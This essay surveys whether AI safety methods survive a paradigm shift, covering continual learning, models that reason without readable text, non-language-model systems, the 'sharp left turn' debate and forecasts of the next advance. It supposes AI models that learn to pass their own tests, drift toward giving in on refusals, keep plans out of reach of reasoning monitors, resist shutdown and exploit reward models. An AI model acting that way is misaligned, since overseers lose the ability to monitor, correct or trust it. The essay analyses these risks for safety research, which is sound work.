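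The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object, often for good reasons, when it refuses a request, so it learns that giving in usually makes people happy. Nobody attacks CodeBot or intends these changes.

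Such changes could be too slow to notice from one week to the next. Suppose CodeBot refuses 99% of dangerous requests at release, and each week's learning lowers that rate by 1% of its current value. After 26 weeks it refuses about 76%. A team that sent it 100 dangerous requests every week couldn't reliably detect a one-point drop since the previous week, but it would see the decline if it compared the results with those at release.

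Frequent testing can be a problem, because a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. Chan suggests tools that work while the model is in use, such as probes, which take little compute, and classifiers that screen each answer. Another option is to test for behavior that should stay constant. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. But Chan notes that researchers haven't applied these tools to continual learning, and that the tools probably won't be enough.

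The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, and a separation between the parts of a network that learn and the parts that keep it safe. None of its proposals is fully developed, and current networks have no such separation. In January 2026 it thought continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for leading models.

Some evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which Chan treats as a weak form of continual learning. Fine-tuning can do more than weaken a model's refusals. In one case Chan describes, a researcher trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a purely pretrained model.

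The five criteria might miss this change. A company could let its model learn from users' thumbs-up ratings, a signal it already uses, while keeping the same network and benchmarks. An engineer could reasonably call that a product update. But a team that had listed "the weights stay fixed" among its assumptions would see the problem at once.

### Models that reason without readable text

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if the text is legible and includes what the monitor is looking for. These are separate assumptions, because a model could write its whole plan in strange shorthand or write in perfect English and leave the plan out. Rewarding readable language would help with the shorthand, but it wouldn't make the model include its plan.

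A more drastic change would let the model reason without writing anything, by passing its internal numbers from one step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information, while a list of 5,000 16-bit numbers could carry up to 80,000 bits. The model might use only a small part of that capacity, but a monitor that reads text would miss any reasoning passed this way.

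Checking each method separately shows that the damage would be uneven:

| Method | Does it need readable reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | Yes |
| Training a model to consult written rules as it reasons | Yes, if graders check the reasoning |
| RLHF on final answers | No |
| Behavioural tests | No, though investigators lose a way to find out why a model misbehaved |
| Probes | No, but they would need fitting to the new model |
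| Debate | No, provided the arguments themselves stay readable |

Developers who want to keep the monitor can treat what the table shows as a drawback of the new design and weigh it against any gain in performance. A team can raise this objection before training begins, because the plan has to specify how the model passes information between steps.

### Systems that are not language models

Some researchers expect the first extremely powerful AI to differ greatly from today's models. It might not start by learning from a large collection of text and other data, or it might not learn by gradient descent, which trains current networks by making small corrections.

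Behavioural tests should transfer most easily, because they need only a system that can attempt a task. The software for running them and searching the results could also remain useful. Researchers could repeat many experiments too, such as training the new system to misbehave in a narrow setting and checking whether the misbehaviour spreads.

Some interpretability tools might also transfer. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that only a few features are active at once. Other systems would plausibly show this pattern too, since a system with broad knowledge needs little of it for any one task. Different systems trained on the same world might also learn similar concepts. If so, researchers could translate the new system's concepts into those of a language model they already understood. Steering seems less likely to transfer, and work on written reasoning would be useless if the new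 system didn't write out its reasoning.

Even a test that still runs on a new kind of system may no longer measure what it did before. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. A different kind of system could give the same answers as a model that doesn't flatter, yet still flatter its users, because it generalises differently from its training. The questionnaire works only if answers predict behaviour, and researchers have confirmed that only in language models. They would have to confirm it for the new system before trusting its score.

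*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out that language models can talk long before they are capable enough to be very dangerous, and that they learn a great deal about human values in pretraining. Few people would think to list "the model understands English" as an assumption of RLHF, because every model they work with does. RLHF taught a robot to do a backflip in 2017 without any English, but current methods for teaching honesty or written rules depend on it.

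Existing language models could also help by monitoring the new system. This adds the assumptions that the monitors are trustworthy and that they can follow what the new system does.

### Will new paradigms make earlier work useless?

The most pessimistic answer is the "sharp left turn" argument. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point start to work well far outside its training, while its alignment would not. The argument is that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, and these lessons reinforce each other, so they extend to new subjects. But a system can think accurately in pursuit of almost any goal, so nothing similar pushes its goals towards the ones people want.

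Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, and gave them desires, such as hunger and lust, that helped them do so. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires but invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Similarly, an AI might learn to accept shutdown in a set of training games, then resist it once it understood that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals.

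The turn differs from a paradigm shift as the five criteria define it, because it could happen without any change in the training method. Soares later asked how a range of alignment proposals would each deal with the turn. This is much like checking each proposal for just one assumption, that alignment keeps up when abilities suddenly extend to new areas.

Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution shapes a brain's learning process, but almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. By Pope's rough count, a human brain makes more than a billion updates in the generation it takes evolution to make one. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture began to preserve what people had learned. AI developers don't discard learning on this scale, so they can't get a comparable jump by starting to preserve it.

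Pope also made an early version of the assumptions check, pairing eight alignment methods with eleven technical advances. Pope expected no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs, though some would need adjustment, such as new settings for RLHF after a change of network design. The main exception was interpretability, because different kinds of network may need different tools. Pope had not tested these predictions, and urged researchers to pick pairs at random and test them. Most of the advances were also modest, such as more efficient use of memory, so they are weak evidence about the large changes that worry people like Soares.

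Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) goes further and argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Reward models are often small additions to a language model, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Young children know what they want well before they can get it. A cautious system can also treat anything it is unsure about as bad. Millidge concedes that a model trained directly against a reward model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses, an effect Gao and colleagues measured.

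However, knowing what people value doesn't make a system act on it. Soares regards a language model's good answers to moral questions as little evidence either way about how it will act. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a network's preference for simple solutions helps its abilities generalise more than it helps its alignment generalise.

Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. People who review each new idea can say whether they like where it leads, but an AI that works for months on its own discoveries will face choices that nobody considered in training. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic. A safety team doesn't have to settle the dispute to use this distinction. It can record how much unsupervised work each of its methods can tolerate.

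People also disagree about what to work on now. One side points out that many fields advance through small improvements that combine easily, such as better data and better optimisers in deep learning. They accept that a new paradigm may make much of this work obsolete, but perhaps only after AI systems have taken over the research. The other side thinks a shift before superintelligence is certain, and that we can't safely leave it to AI. An AI might produce alignment research that looks good to its human users but fails under the next paradigm, and people who understood only the current one couldn't tell. Leaving alignment research to AI therefore relies on the same assumption that raters can judge the output.

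A compromise is to look for principles that will survive a paradigm shift. In 1918 Emmy Noether published a proof that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Her proof applied only to classical physics, but the principle also holds in quantum mechanics. For alignment, a good candidate is over-optimisation, which has affected both game-playing agents and reasoning models.

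Such principles are harder to identify in advance, and people can disagree about them even afterwards. When Chris Olah's interpretability team moved from image networks to transformers, some observers thought it had to start almost from scratch. Others thought its rapid progress showed that a central idea had carried over, namely that networks contain small circuits with identifiable functions.

### How soon might a new paradigm come?

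*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates how long the next major advance in AI will take. It responds to people who think human-level AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. The estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, and Alexander puts the chance of one within three years at 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance of that importance is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within five.

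These figures follow from a simple formula. If we happen to be looking at a random moment in the interval between two advances, the chance that the next one comes within x years is

P = x / (t + x).

With t = 9, this gives a chance of 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. With t = 16, the chance within five years is 5/21, or about 24%.

The calculation is correct, but it uses very little evidence. If such advances arrive at random, once every 30 years on average, there is a 74% chance of going nine years without one, so the wait since 2017 is only weak evidence against that rate. We can't determine the rate from the date alone, and the forecast depends on it. The chance of a new advance reaches 25% after 8.6 years if the average is 30 years, but after 1.4 years if the average is five.

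The answer also depends on which advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks includes RLHF in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If we count changes as important as the move to reasoning models, t is only two years, and the chance of another within eight months is 25%. A forecast of the next paradigm shift therefore has the same problem of definition as the five criteria.

Alexander expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI's own contributions, to speed up progress beyond what Lindy's Law suggests. But Alexander also argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling up language models still works, which would delay the next paradigm. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

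Safety teams might have months instead of years to check their methods after the next paradigm is discovered. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They already have the computing power, so the next paradigm could reach full size much sooner. That is a reason to write the lists of assumptions now.

### Where the check can fail

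The most dangerous assumptions will be the ones nobody thought to write down, like the accuracy of Kasper's gap mechanism. Someone listing the assumptions of a safety test in 2019 might not have included "the model can't tell that this is a test", which now seems obvious. People from another specialty may notice what the experts take for granted. Trying old tools on unusual models could also reveal assumptions nobody would have guessed, much as Pope suggested trying random pairs of methods and advances.

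Many assumptions also fail by degrees. Suppose raters pick the better of two short replies 90% of the time, but the better of two week-long projects only 55% of the time. If q is the share they get right, the number of comparisons needed to learn which kind of work is better, with a given confidence, is proportional to

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

If rater accuracy falls from 90% to 55%, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of about 176. RLHF would still work in principle, though few companies would pay for it. At 50% no number of comparisons is enough, and below 50% more ratings make the training worse. If the team lists only "raters can judge the output", readers can't tell a problem that is expensive to fix from one that more ratings can't fix, so the team should write down a measurement and a limit wherever it can.

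Assumptions can also interact, as parts do in an architectural innovation. A refusal test might still work with longer tasks or with new tools but fail when a model has both. A team with ten methods and five assumptions for each has 50 assumptions and 1,225 possible pairs to check.

The check can also raise false alarms. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents from scratch. A cautious observer might have listed this as a condition of their method and predicted that the method would fail on the pretrained GPT-2, but it worked. Hindsight is as much a problem here as it was for Henderson and Clark's grid. Nobody has shown that teams can pick the right assumptions beforehand, and testing this would again require recording predictions before training.

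### Using the criteria as prompts

The criteria can still help a team decide when to go back to its lists, and which assumptions to examine first:

| Sign of change | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Developers adopt a different standard of success | Which kinds of bad behaviour no longer cost the model any reward? |
| Other companies copy a new recipe | Which of our methods have we never tried on a model trained this way? |
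| Feedback comes from a new source | Can the new judge detect what the old one did, and can the model fool it? |
| A scaling curve bends or jumps | Is the model now much more capable than its raters, monitors or tests allow for? |
| An existing tool fails | Which other methods need the condition that has just failed? |

In the last row, a tool's failure helps a team decide which other methods to check, even though it doesn't help as a forecast. If a monitor fails because the model's reasoning has become unreadable, the team should immediately check any safety training that grades the reasoning, but it has no particular reason to doubt its collection of dangerous requests. Regular checks are still necessary because a change like continual learning might produce none of these warning signs until a tool had already failed.
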